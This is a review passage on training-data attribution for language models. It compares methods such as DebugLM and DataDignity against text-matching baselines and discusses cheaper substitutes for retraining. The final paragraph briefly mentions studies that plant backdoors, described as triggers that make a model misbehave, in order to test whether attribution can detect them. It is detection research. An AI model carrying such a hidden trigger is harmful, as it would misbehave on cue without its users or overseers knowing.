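A method can often identify the right training data by comparing words, without examining the model. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five datasets and taught them to tag each answer with the dataset behind it. The table shows how often each method identified the right dataset.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
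| BM25 (keyword search) | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |

DebugLM scored only 1.5 points higher than simple text matching, and a classifier with no access to the model's activations scored higher than both. The datasets covered such different subjects, including medical advice and fictional authors, that the text was usually enough to identify the source dataset. DebugLM had a clear advantage when Mo and colleagues restricted answers to a single letter, which left the text-matching methods little to compare. But DebugLM still received the question as input, so a fair baseline should match the question as well as the answer. DebugLM's tags are also learned predictions, and a correct tag doesn't show that the model would have answered differently if it hadn't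 been trained on that dataset.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles, then asked the models questions about the articles. To make text matching harder, they included candidate documents that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but deleted or altered the facts needed for the answer. They scored each method by the share of answers for which it put the right article, or a version with the same facts, in its top ten.

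The best of eleven text-matching methods scored 37.3% on average, even though Li and colleagues picked the best one separately for each model and type of question. A ranker trained on other articles scored 52.2%. On plain questions, text matching scored 55.7% and the ranker 77.2%, but on indirect ones they scored only 12.0% and 17.7%. Another method combined text similarity with the model's activations and scored 42.3%. About 96% of the gain from combining them came from text similarity, though without that comparison it could easily have been credited to the activations.

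Even the better scores measure whether a training example supports an answer more than whether it caused the answer. The models had also seen rewritten versions of each article, so removing the original might not change the answer. Li and colleagues warn against treating a high rank as a definitive causal claim. A training example can also influence an answer without resembling it, and a benchmark like this would count ranking that example highly as a mistake. To claim that a method finds causes, a researcher should show that it predicts the effects of retraining better than text matching does.

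### What can stand in for retraining

An LDS test can take hundreds of training runs. Chen and colleagues needed far fewer, but their training and evaluation still used about 800 GPU-hours on models no larger than 160M parameters. They also used 384 GPU-hours to rank samples for OLMo-2-7B, but didn't retrain it. Nautiyal's method reduces the compute needed to produce scores, though not to test them, by saving gradients during training. This adds only 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune Pythia-1B.

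One test that needs less compute is to retrain the model from a saved checkpoint, covering only the period in which the behaviour develops. This can show that the chosen samples mattered during that period, but not whether earlier or later data would have had the same effect.

A smaller model can also be used to choose samples for a larger one. Synthetic text based on the 14M model's top samples raised the 160M model's induction score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on the 160M model's own top samples. This is good evidence that the same kind of text helps both models, but it doesn't show that they would rank individual samples in the same order.

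For a large model, the most practical test is often to plant facts through fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune several copies of the model on invented articles, leave a different random group of articles out of each copy's training data, and check whether the attribution scores predict which answers disappear. Every paraphrase of an omitted article must also be left out. This tests the method on the model of interest, although facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to trace than those learned in pretraining.

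Tests with planted examples also need simple baselines. When Nautiyal planted mislabelled examples and backdoors, which are triggers that make a model misbehave, gradient attribution found them no better than ranking examples by gradient size or activation similarity.
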